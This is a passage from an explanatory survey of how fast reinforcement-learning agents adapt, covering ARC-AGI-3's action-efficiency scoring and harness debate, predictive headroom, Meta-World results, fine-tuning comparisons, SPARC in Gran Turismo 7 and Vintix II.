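Human players also attempted the hand-written tasks, and the team concluded that AdA adapts on a timescale comparable to trained human players. The players' lag matters a lot when an episode lasts less than a minute, so the comparison is more about pace than skill. On some tasks, either AdA or the players succeeded, but not both, and curves averaged over all the tasks hide this. Despite these problems, the finding that AdA needed minutes of experience rather than days still holds.

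### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, each with its own rules, instead of a shared simulator. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes and lag don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The instructions for a language model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explain only how to reply.

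Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and decided that random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries. Twenty-five games are public. The other 110 are private and harder, and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation scores commercial models on 55 of these private games.

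About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt, with a limit of 30 minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it, and on that basis states that humans can solve 100% of the games, although a typical person can't solve them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end.

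### From actions to a score

The benchmark's metric is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent finishes it in $a$ actions, the agent's score for the level is basically

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores $(10/20)^2 = 25\%$, and one that takes 10 scores 100%. An agent scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

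RHAE counts every action from the agent's first contact with the game, including those it takes to find out what the keys do. The agent gets no uncounted practice episodes, so RHAE is closest to the "experience needed to reach a threshold" measures, where the threshold is completing the level. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking is not counted.

Squaring punishes slow play. Without it, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would get half marks, which the designers considered too generous. The score for a game is then a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. An invented game with five levels shows how this works:

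| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 6.70 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 44.7%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 66.7%, so that excellent play on early levels can't make up for failing the last one. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

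The cap on level 3 needs some care, because the foundation has published two versions of it. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio $h/a$ to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.3225. The text beside the equation gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also says a level can earn at most 1.15, and ARC Prize's software changelog for 14 April describes the change as a rise in the score cap from 100% to 115%. The official rule therefore seems to be to square first and cap afterwards:

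$$S=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

This affects how much one slow level matters. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still score 100% for the game if, on the last level, it takes up to about 20% more actions than the baseline under the square-first rule, or up to about 68% more under the printed equation.

ARC Prize made this allowance because some testers had beaten the baseline on every level but one and still scored below 100%, which it thought unfair. With the allowance, a perfect score doesn't quite guarantee that the agent was at least as efficient as the median person on every level, although ARC Prize writes that it does.

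To save money, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. With a baseline of 10, the agent has 50 actions, and the lowest possible score for finishing is 4%. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, since anything slower would earn almost nothing. That is true of the level itself, but the levels come in order. If the cut-off ends the game, an agent that is slow to understand level 2 also loses all the later levels, even if it would have played them well.

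### Who counts as the median person?

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the slower of the two middle results when the number of finishers is even. It used to be the second-best result, but ARC Prize found that a lucky early choice could then decide the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so an agent that scores 100% is well above the average tester.

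The hardest levels carry the most weight, and the fewest people finish them. Only two of the 12 people who tried the public game sp80 completed it, so by the foundation's rule the baseline for its last level is the slower of their two results. The payments may also have made the baselines easier to beat, because testers earned five dollars for each game they solved and no bonus for solving it in few actions.

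In *momom2's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking" (choosing an analysis to get the desired result). In momom2's view, the metric penalizes performance below the human level and hides performance above it, making it nearly a yes-or-no measure. momom2 is right that it hides performance above the human level, and this became important once agents got good. An agent that needs half as many actions as people on every level gets the same 100% as one that needs the same number.

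The low scores at launch, however, came from unfinished levels rather than from squaring. Any level finished within the cut-off earns at least 4%, so a model that scored 0.5% overall must have failed levels worth at least seven-eighths of the total weight.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the top model on the official leaderboard, with 0.50%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%. The news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% and solved five games that no model had solved before.

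GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results because the foundation had started using two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's memory and passes its moves to the game. With the *standard* harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

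| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the model scores higher if its reasoning persists than if it has only its notes, by 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. More effort helps a lot when the model has only its notes and hardly at all when its reasoning persists. One plausible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again at every move, so the effort it spends on each move matters more.

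GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. This figure must come from runs with the adapter, because an agent that finished and beat the baseline on 96% of levels would have scored higher than 62.7%.

Other companies' models caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard-harness scores that the foundation released on 4 December for three of these models. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the foundation uses only the standard harness and the adapter, so the 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 must come from the adapter.

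| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

At that point, only a few models could adapt this quickly. In November, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier set of static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can find a rule from a few worked examples evidently may not be able to discover one by acting.

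### Which harness is fair?

OpenAI had started the argument in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring far worse than its other abilities suggested. Its researchers looked at the game records and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, leaving only the list of moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one to retain reasoning and one to summarise a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

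OpenAI argues that models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning and have the same access when customers use them, so a test that removes it doesn't measure the system customers use. Removing that reasoning is much like wiping RL²'s hidden state after every action and leaving a short note instead, which would make RL² adapt badly too.

The foundation used a bare harness because, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues, people can build so much of their own insight into a harness that the score reflects their intelligence instead of the model's. For example, with a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Identical settings also make it easier to compare models from different companies.

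This argument works against harnesses built for the games, but retained reasoning is a general feature and contains no hints about how to play. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark series, considers general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as the settings and cost are reported clearly.

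The change of model made at least as much difference as the change of memory. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with retained reasoning and summaries, but it reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored over 98% on the private ones. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates what the gap shows.

Both harnesses test the model together with a memory, though the standard harness supplies a poorer one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter, so even the ranking depends on the harness. The speed of adaptation therefore depends on both the model and its memory. Anyone who wants to know how fast a product will adapt should test it with the memory it will have in use, and test it again if that memory changes. The standard harness is more useful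 for the narrower question of how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

### What an action count leaves out

RHAE doesn't account for the cost of computation or the time taken. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run in the table cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or less than $20 per game. People were slower by the benchmark's measure but far cheaper. A median human attempt took 7.4 minutes, while an agent could think for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

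The measure also treats all actions equally. The foundation argues that the action count covers risk, because an agent that acts less is exposed to fewer hazards. This holds only if hazards are spread evenly over actions. Some ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo action, and human testers could restart a level at any time, so the worst mistake adds only a few extra moves. A robot that takes three actions to learn how a gas valve works has adapted quickly by this measure, even if the second action caused a leak.

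The published score for each setting is also a single average, which shows little about how much the result would vary if the same agent replayed the same games. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.3 points higher at high effort than at maximum effort. That difference could easily be chance, and so could similar differences between the leading models.

Finally, the human testers had never seen the games, but it is harder to be sure that a model is equally unprepared. The private games guard against memorised solutions, but less well against a developer who generates thousands of similar games and trains on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the benchmark's number code for colours, which nobody had given it. Training on similar games would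 be a form of meta-training. The resulting speed would be real on games of this type, but it would measure adaptation within a familiar family of tasks, as it did for AdA in XLand.

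## Do the standard benchmarks test adaptation?

An agent can score well on held-out tasks in several standard meta-RL benchmarks without adapting. Sometimes the observation reveals the task. If the circle robot had a camera and the goal were bright red, an ordinary policy trained on many goals would drive straight to a new one without needing memory. In other cases, one policy suits every task. A robot that takes short, careful steps may walk acceptably at every level of friction in a test, and an agent that estimated the friction first would hardly do better. ARC-AGI-3 avoids much of this problem by hiding each game's rules, but most research on classical meta-RL uses simulated robots, where the problem is harder to spot.

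### How much is left to infer?

In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) propose *predictive headroom*, a measure of how much information an environment really hides.

Their main example is a small grid room with a hidden wind. The simulator draws a new wind for each episode, and after every move the wind may push the agent one more cell. An agent crossing the room drifts downwind, so its position soon indicates the wind's direction. Once it reaches the downwind wall, the wind can't push it any further. Knowing the wind therefore doesn't help much in predicting the next step once the agent has drifted or reached the wall.

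Let $\theta$ be the hidden context, here the wind, and let $T_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ in that context. A predictor that doesn't know $\theta$ can at best use an average over contexts, $\bar T_d$. This average weights each context by how often it was the active one when the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. Predictive headroom is the average advantage of a predictor that does know $\theta$:

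$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{emp}}=\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,s,a)\sim d}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\bar T_d(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)=I_d(\theta;s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of contexts, states and actions in the collected data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much worse the average predicts than the true probabilities do. The right-hand side is the same quantity written as mutual information, which is the information the context adds about the next state when the current state and action are known.

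Suppose the wind always pushes the agent one cell, either east or west with equal probability. In a cell the agent reaches equally often under both winds, the headroom is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In a cell where 95% of visits happen under the westward wind, it is only 0.20 nats, even though the winds' effects differ just as much.

Smirnov and colleagues compare headroom with two reference values. Both use $J(s,a)$, the divergence between contexts when every context has its original probability, whatever the agent's position suggests. The first, structural variation, is the average $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[J]$ over a fixed distribution $\mu$ of states and actions. In the wind example, $\mu$ gives equal weight to every open position, direction and action. The second, $\mathbb{E}_{d}[J]$, averages over the states and actions in the collected data, so it covers only what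 the agent actually visits. The team ran 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three environments:

| Environment | Structural variation | Same, at visited states | Predictive headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance (actions fail at a hidden rate) | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor (a hidden corner pulls on a moving point) | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In the wind room, the value falls from 0.871 to 0.620 nats because the agent spends much of its time where different winds have similar effects. It then falls to 0.077 nats because the agent's position already indicates the wind. Knowing the wind would multiply the probability given to the true next state by an average (geometric mean) of about 2.4 at 0.871 nats, but by only 1.08 at 0.077 nats. Resistance also has low headroom, but there the contexts hardly differ.

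Stronger winds may not make such a test harder, because Smirnov and colleagues found that headroom can stay low as the variation grows. Moving the agent to a random position and direction worked better because it erased the evidence about the wind in the agent's state. With the same winds, headroom rose from 0.078 without resets to 0.411 with a reset every 10 steps and 0.723 with one every two steps. In the attractor environment, resetting only the position raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.143, because the point's velocity still carried evidence about the pull. Resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473. An agent without memory can therefore benefit from earlier events in an episode if the state preserves a trace of them.

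These results come from three synthetic environments whose exact probabilities the researchers knew. The actions were random, and a trained policy would visit different states, so its headroom needs a separate measurement. The measure also covers only one step at a time. Friction might barely affect one step of a walking robot but still determine whether it falls over within a minute. The measure also leaves out rewards, so predictive headroom is exactly zero for the circle robot, whose tasks differ only in where the reward is, even though the robot can't succeed reliably without finding out where the goal is. Low headroom is therefore a reason to examine a benchmark that varies the dynamics more closely, but it doesn't prove that adaptation is unnecessary.

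### What Meta-World holds out

In 2019, a common meta-RL test asked a simulated robot to run at different speeds. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, argued that no agent could learn to acquire entirely new skills from such narrow training. They built 50 kinds of manipulation task for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, pushing a puck and pulling a lever. Each kind is a *task family*, within which the positions of objects and goals vary. Their three meta-RL tests are:

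| Test | Meta-training | Meta-testing |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | one family, 50 sets of object and goal positions | the same family, 50 new sets of positions |
| ML10 | 10 families | 5 other families |
| ML45 | 45 families | 5 other families |

ML1 tests adaptation within a familiar family of tasks. ML10 and ML45 test it on new families, though Yu and colleagues chose the training families to resemble the test families. The agent receives no task label, only 39 numbers that include the positions of the gripper and of up to two objects. In ML1, zeros replace the goal's position, so the agent has to discover it.

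For ML10 and ML45, researchers disagree about whether the agent sees the goal. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, state that meta-RL agents don't see it. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, show it to every agent they test and call this standard. *MATE* (2026) also includes goal information, and draws a new task family at the start of every episode, so an agent can't use one episode to infer the next one's family. Its ten families include sweep-into, one of the held-out families in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025). Scores "on ML10" from different papers may therefore measure quite different abilities.

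An attempt usually counts as a success if the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, for example 5 centimetres. Yu and colleagues reported these success rates in 2019:

| Method | ML10, training | ML10, held out | ML45, training | ML45, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43.2% | 20% |
| PEARL | 42.8% | 0% | 11.4% | 30% |

They concluded that the methods struggled even to learn the training tasks. But MAML did better on the held-out families than on its training families in both tests, which suggests that some held-out families were easier. There are only five held-out families, so mastering one adds 20 percentage points to the average. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* reports MAML's success rate on each one, for an average of 13.2%. The agent succeeded 42% of the time at closing a door,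 20% at sweep-into, 4% at opening a drawer, and never at lever-pull or shelf-place. Closing a door accounts for nearly two-thirds of the average, and opening a door was one of the training families.

### An undocumented change of rewards

McLean and colleagues found that, at some point after the benchmark's release, a second set of reward functions (V2) replaced the first (V1) without any documentation. For picking up an object and placing it, the maximum reward per step is about 1,200 in V1 and 10 in V2. Later papers compared their scores with published scores from the other version. The version can have a large effect on scores. In ordinary multi-task training on ten families, a method called PaCo had a success rate of 73.6% with V2 and 26.2% with V1.

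In the meta-RL tests, with ten training runs per method, the change made a large difference to RL² but no significant difference to MAML. With the V1 rewards, RL² did about as badly as in 2019. McLean and colleagues attribute this to RL² taking the reward as an input, which made it hard to train on the large, unscaled V1 rewards. With V2, they found no significant difference between RL² and MAML. The 26-point gap between them on ML10 in 2019 may therefore be due more to the size of the rewards than to how each method adapts.

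They also found that MAML performed about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 families. Their new release lets researchers choose either set of rewards, and they recommend rerunning competing methods instead of copying published numbers.

*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) uses V2 throughout. Its agent, GLiBRL, maintains an exact probability distribution over the parameters of a simple task model and updates it after each step. On both ML10 and ML45, GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate of the methods compared, over ten training runs. On ML10, however, MAML had a slightly better average rank across tasks (2.25 versus 2.50), so GLiBRL's overall lead doesn't mean it was better at each task.

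### METTA: over 50% on new families

Najar and colleagues report a success rate of over 50% on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45, up to 40 percentage points higher than other methods. Their agent, METTA, has two kinds of memory. Within an episode, a small network inside the agent updates its weights at every step as it learns to predict one transformation of the agent's latest experience from another. At the end of the episode, the agent stores a summary that it can use in later episodes. The policy's weights stay fixed.

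The experiments compared METTA with RL², MAML, PEARL, VariBAD and three agents that use Transformers: TrMRL, ECET and AMAGO. Each method had five training runs and the same number of interactions with the environment. METTA trained on sequences of five episodes per task, but the test allowed 25.

Najar and colleagues don't report how much METTA improves between the first and last episodes on ML10 or ML45, but they did test versions of the agent with one part removed. Without the summaries of earlier episodes, success on ML10's held-out families stayed at around 30%. Roughly 20 points of METTA's score therefore seem to depend on information from earlier episodes, which is good evidence that the agent adapts.

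Switching off the memory updates within an episode, by contrast, made little difference on ML10. Najar and colleagues explain that the agent can see the goal there and only has to recognise the task family, which is easy. On the ML1 pushing task, which differs mainly in that the goal is hidden, the full agent did much better from the first episode, and the version without updates still hadn't caught up after 25 episodes.

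The most detailed figures come from a 7-by-7-cell maze where the only reward is at the goal. Each agent had ten episodes on each held-out combination of start and goal.

| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode (maximum 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |

The overlap is the number of cells visited in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number visited in either. An agent that has found the goal should take the same route again, so high overlap is a bad sign only if the agent is still searching. But TrMRL needed 373 steps on average and visited the same cells in every episode, so its failures apparently had no effect on where it searched next. METTA searched more widely, though its overlap was still high.

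Other recent results on new families vary widely. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the MetaBFM agent on ML45. When the agent relied only on inferring the task from experience, and its guesses varied enough, it kept improving for 25 episodes on the training families, but its success on the five held-out families stayed near zero. Improvement on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence of adaptation to new ones. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 56.8% on the new families of ML10 and 37.5% on those of ML45. Its method learns by imitation and fine-tunes on a few examples of each new task, so its scores aren't comparable with those of agents that have to learn by trial and error.

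### Does simpler training work as well?

Meta-training is complicated and takes a lot of compute. A simpler approach is to train one policy on all the training tasks together, then *fine-tune* it by continuing ordinary reinforcement learning on the new task. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compares this approach with RL², PEARL and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Fine-tuning did as well as meta-RL or better on all three sets of tasks tested, in which the agent sees images.

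- In Coinrun, a platform game, they trained on up to 10,000 levels and tested on 20 new ones. Fine-tuning learned fastest and finished highest, and RL² didn't improve at all.
- In RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, they trained on ten tasks and tested on an eleventh, with five different choices of test task. Fine-tuning matched Reptile and clearly beat PEARL.
- On five unfamiliar Atari games, results varied greatly, and even training from scratch was competitive.

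PEARL's result on RLBench shows why the adaptation curve matters. PEARL started at the same level as the other pretrained agents and then failed to improve. Mandi and colleagues attribute its score to its earlier training rather than to learning during the test. Someone who saw only the final score could easily have mistaken it for evidence of adaptation.

*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for agents that learn from demonstrations. Multi-task training outperformed meta-learning on the same kind of data, and fine-tuning looked more practical when the agent had more demonstrations.

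Supporters of meta-RL can reply that these comparisons don't test what meta-RL is for, which includes adapting quickly. Mandi and colleagues allowed two million steps of fine-tuning on each Coinrun level and 100,000 on each Atari game, more than a robot in someone's kitchen could take. You and Kurniawati stress adaptation from minimal data, and score their agent from its first step on a new task, without any fine-tuning.

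The other issue is whether the task is hidden. Mandi and colleagues assumed that a single observation always reveals the task. For example, one image is enough to tell Pong from Breakout. They suggest that PEARL failed because it never needed to use its experience during training to work out which task it faced. Their study is therefore strong evidence against using meta-RL when the agent can see what the task is, but weak evidence when the task is hidden, as in ML1.

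The newer studies by Najar and colleagues and by You and Kurniawati don't include multi-task training with fine-tuning as a baseline, although Mandi and colleagues had urged researchers to include it and cited an earlier study in which fine-tuning beat RL² and MAML on ML10 and ML45. METTA beats other meta-RL methods by a large margin, but it is still unknown whether it would also beat a fine-tuned policy, and with how much experience.

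### Controls that isolate adaptation

Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise measures it is hard to tell whether an ability is genuine meta-learning. A benchmark can make this much easier by including two more agents. One is a memoryless baseline, with the same training tasks and a similar network, but no access to earlier steps or episodes. The other receives the hidden context, such as the friction or the position of the goal, as part of its observation. The gap between them indicates how much an agent could gain by working out the context for itself. Two invented benchmarks show the difference:

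| | Memoryless agent | Meta-RL agent | Agent told the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark X | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Benchmark Y | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The meta-RL agent scores higher on X than on Y, but its memory adds only 0.03 on X, compared with 0.40 on Y. This comparison measures memory's effect on reward directly, so it also covers cases that predictive headroom misses, such as a hidden goal.

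Researchers need to train the memoryless agent separately. If they remove the memory from a trained agent, it may fail only because its policy depends on that input. The agent that knows the context isn't an entirely fair target, because it doesn't have to spend time exploring, and even a Bayes-optimal agent without that knowledge may score lower. A label for a task family that the agent never trained on also carries no information. Further training on the test tasks, as in the Adaptive Agent study, gives a more useful upper reference.

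The benchmark should also publish the full adaptation curve from the first episode. McLean and colleagues score an agent only after ten episodes of adaptation, while You and Kurniawati score theirs from the start, so their results aren't directly comparable.

An agent can adapt and still produce a flat curve if it adapts within the first episode. In Najar and colleagues' test on a simulated runner that has to find a hidden target speed, METTA did well from the first episode and then stayed level, probably because it had worked out the speed within that episode. Comparing it with the memoryless baseline would reveal this, since an agent without memory can't match a target speed it can't see. Another check is to wipe the agent's memory between episodes. If the curve stays the same, nothing the agent remembered from earlier episodes affected its score.

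## How well do agents adapt to tasks unlike their training tasks?

An agent that passes these controls can adapt, but perhaps only to tasks like those it trained on. How well it adapts to a new task depends on how that task differs from the training tasks. For the walking robot that trained on floors of varying friction, a new floor could have a friction level between the trained ones, or it could be more slippery than any floor in the trained range. The sliding door is a new kind of task.

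In recent experiments, agents usually coped with new values inside the training range and often with values moderately outside it. They mostly failed at new kinds of task unless someone first showed them what to do.

These cases overlap when tasks vary in several ways at once. A robot may have trained with heavy loads and on slippery floors, but never with both at once. The load and the friction are then each within the range covered in training, but their combination is new.

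### One driver for 100 unfamiliar cars

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) mainly tested agents on values outside the training range. They ranked about 500 cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their mass, size, weight distribution, type of drive train and other features were. They trained the agents on the most ordinary 80% and tested them on the other 20%.

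SPARC trains two policies at the same time. An expert policy receives the car's true features, which a small network turns into a short code. The other policy learns to reproduce this code from its last 50 observations and actions, without receiving the features. Only this second policy drives in the test, and its weights stay fixed, so it adapts in context. An older method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), finishes training the expert before it starts training the other policy.

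A memoryless agent and an agent that was told the car's features served as controls for measuring how much adaptation helps. The table gives the share of unfamiliar cars with which each agent completed a lap.

| Agent | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Memory, no expert | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
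| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Told the features | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC completed the most laps overall, but on Grand Valley the memoryless agent completed laps with only about three fewer cars, and on Catalunya it was slightly faster than SPARC. SPARC's memory made a large difference only on the Nürburgring, a 25-kilometre track, so one fixed way of driving evidently suits most of the unfamiliar cars.

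The agent that was given the cars' features had the best lap-time score with familiar cars on every track, but on two tracks it completed the fewest laps with unfamiliar cars. Most likely, its network had never learned to act on such unusual feature values. Poor inference can't explain the result, because the agent had no hidden features to infer. An agent can therefore fail to adapt to a new task even when it has exact information about how that task differs.

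A second experiment controlled the range more precisely by varying one car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training, then between 50% and 150% in the test. Outside the training range, SPARC completed laps in 99.9% of cases, compared with 98.75% for the memoryless agent. RMA had the most trouble when the car was light and its engine was powerful, since both changes make the car accelerate faster.

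The team also tested simulated walking and running robots in winds drawn from a range twice as wide as in training. On HalfCheetah, SPARC averaged 10,018 points and the memoryless agent 5,725. On Walker2d, SPARC averaged 2,528 and the memoryless agent 2,496, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

SPARC lost some performance on familiar cars compared with simpler agents. The agent with a memory but no expert had a better lap-time score by about 1% on Grand Valley, 1.5% on Catalunya and 2.7% on the Nürburgring. Even the memoryless agent scored better than SPARC. Someone who expects only familiar cars would therefore do better with a simpler agent.

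The game's developers later changed its physics, and Grooten and colleagues didn't know exactly how. Without retraining, SPARC completed laps with more than 95% of the unfamiliar cars, compared with about 90% for the agent that knew the features. This is good evidence of robustness because nobody designed the change to suit the agent, but it only covers changes in how cars handle.

### With and without an expert's example

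*Vintix II* covers all three cases with a single agent. The agent has 928 million weights and was trained on 209 tasks in ten domains. In training, it received a shuffled set of past steps from a task and learned to predict an expert's next action. The main test used 46 held-out tasks, and another changed the physics of 11 simulated bodies the agent had seen in training.

Each task had two tests. In the *cold start*, the agent began with no experience of the task and had to collect its own. In the *prompted* test, it began with up to 2,500 steps recorded from an expert. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour is 0 and the expert is 1, and the table gives simple averages over the tasks in seven of the domains.

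| Domain | What is new | Cold start | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | mixed weather, after hot and cool | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Industrial Benchmark (plant control) | setpoints of 80–100, after 0–75 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | changed gravity and viscosity | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | five task families | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Kinetix (2D physics) | six tasks | 0.3 | 0.3 |
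| HumEnv (humanoid) | three objectives | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | four tasks | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Mixed weather is roughly inside the training range, while the setpoints and changed physics are outside it. The agent did nearly as well as the expert on all of these, but poorly on the new kinds of task in the last four rows. Since the domains differ in difficulty, the fairest comparison is within Meta-World. There, from a cold start, the agent scored 0.85 on new goal positions in familiar task families and about 0.2 on new families. METTA, however, succeeded on new families more than half the time.

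The expert's example raised the agent's score on three of Meta-World's five new task families, from 0.6 to 1.0 for locking a door, from 0.2 to 0.9 for unlocking one and from 0.1 to 1.0 for inserting an object by hand. On the other two families, the agent scored zero with or without the example. Because the example contains a solution, the score with it measures how well the agent imitates. Only the score without it tests whether the agent can learn by trial and error.

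The difference appears even on familiar task families. On pushing a coffee mug, which was in the training set, the agent scored 0.0 from a cold start and 1.0 with an example. It could do the task but apparently couldn't work out what the task was without help. *Vintix II* likewise concludes that such agents are good at using what they know but still limited in exploring.

A score below zero means the agent did worse than random behaviour. With the two robot hands, it scored −1.3 from a cold start at closing a door outward. It had matched the expert at closing a door inward, which was one of its training tasks, so it may have used the same routine on the outward door. The researchers couldn't run a fifth held-out task for the hands because the network's inputs and outputs were the wrong size, so they counted it as 0. A robot given a new sensor or tool in an open world would face a similar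 limit.

Scores near 1 can also be misleading, because the expert may do poorly too. Under the changed physics, the expert scored only 222 points at balancing a pendulum, compared with 1,000 under normal physics. The agent's score of 0.8 on this task therefore corresponds to about 180 points, less than a fifth of the expert's normal score.

### Why more evidence may not help

Suppose a robot trained on goals that were always directly to its left or directly to its right, each half the time. The goal is hard to spot, so a look in the correct direction finds it only 80% of the time. The robot looks left and sees nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is on the right is now

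$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{nothing on the left})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.2}\approx 0.83$$

After a second empty look to the left, the probability rises to 96%. This reasoning is correct as long as the goal must be on one side or the other.

If the goal is instead behind the robot, the robot turns right, looks twice without finding it, and returns to its starting 50–50 belief between left and right. It can go on switching sides forever. "Behind" never occurred in training, so it started with a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by the strength of the evidence, so it stays at zero whatever the robot sees.

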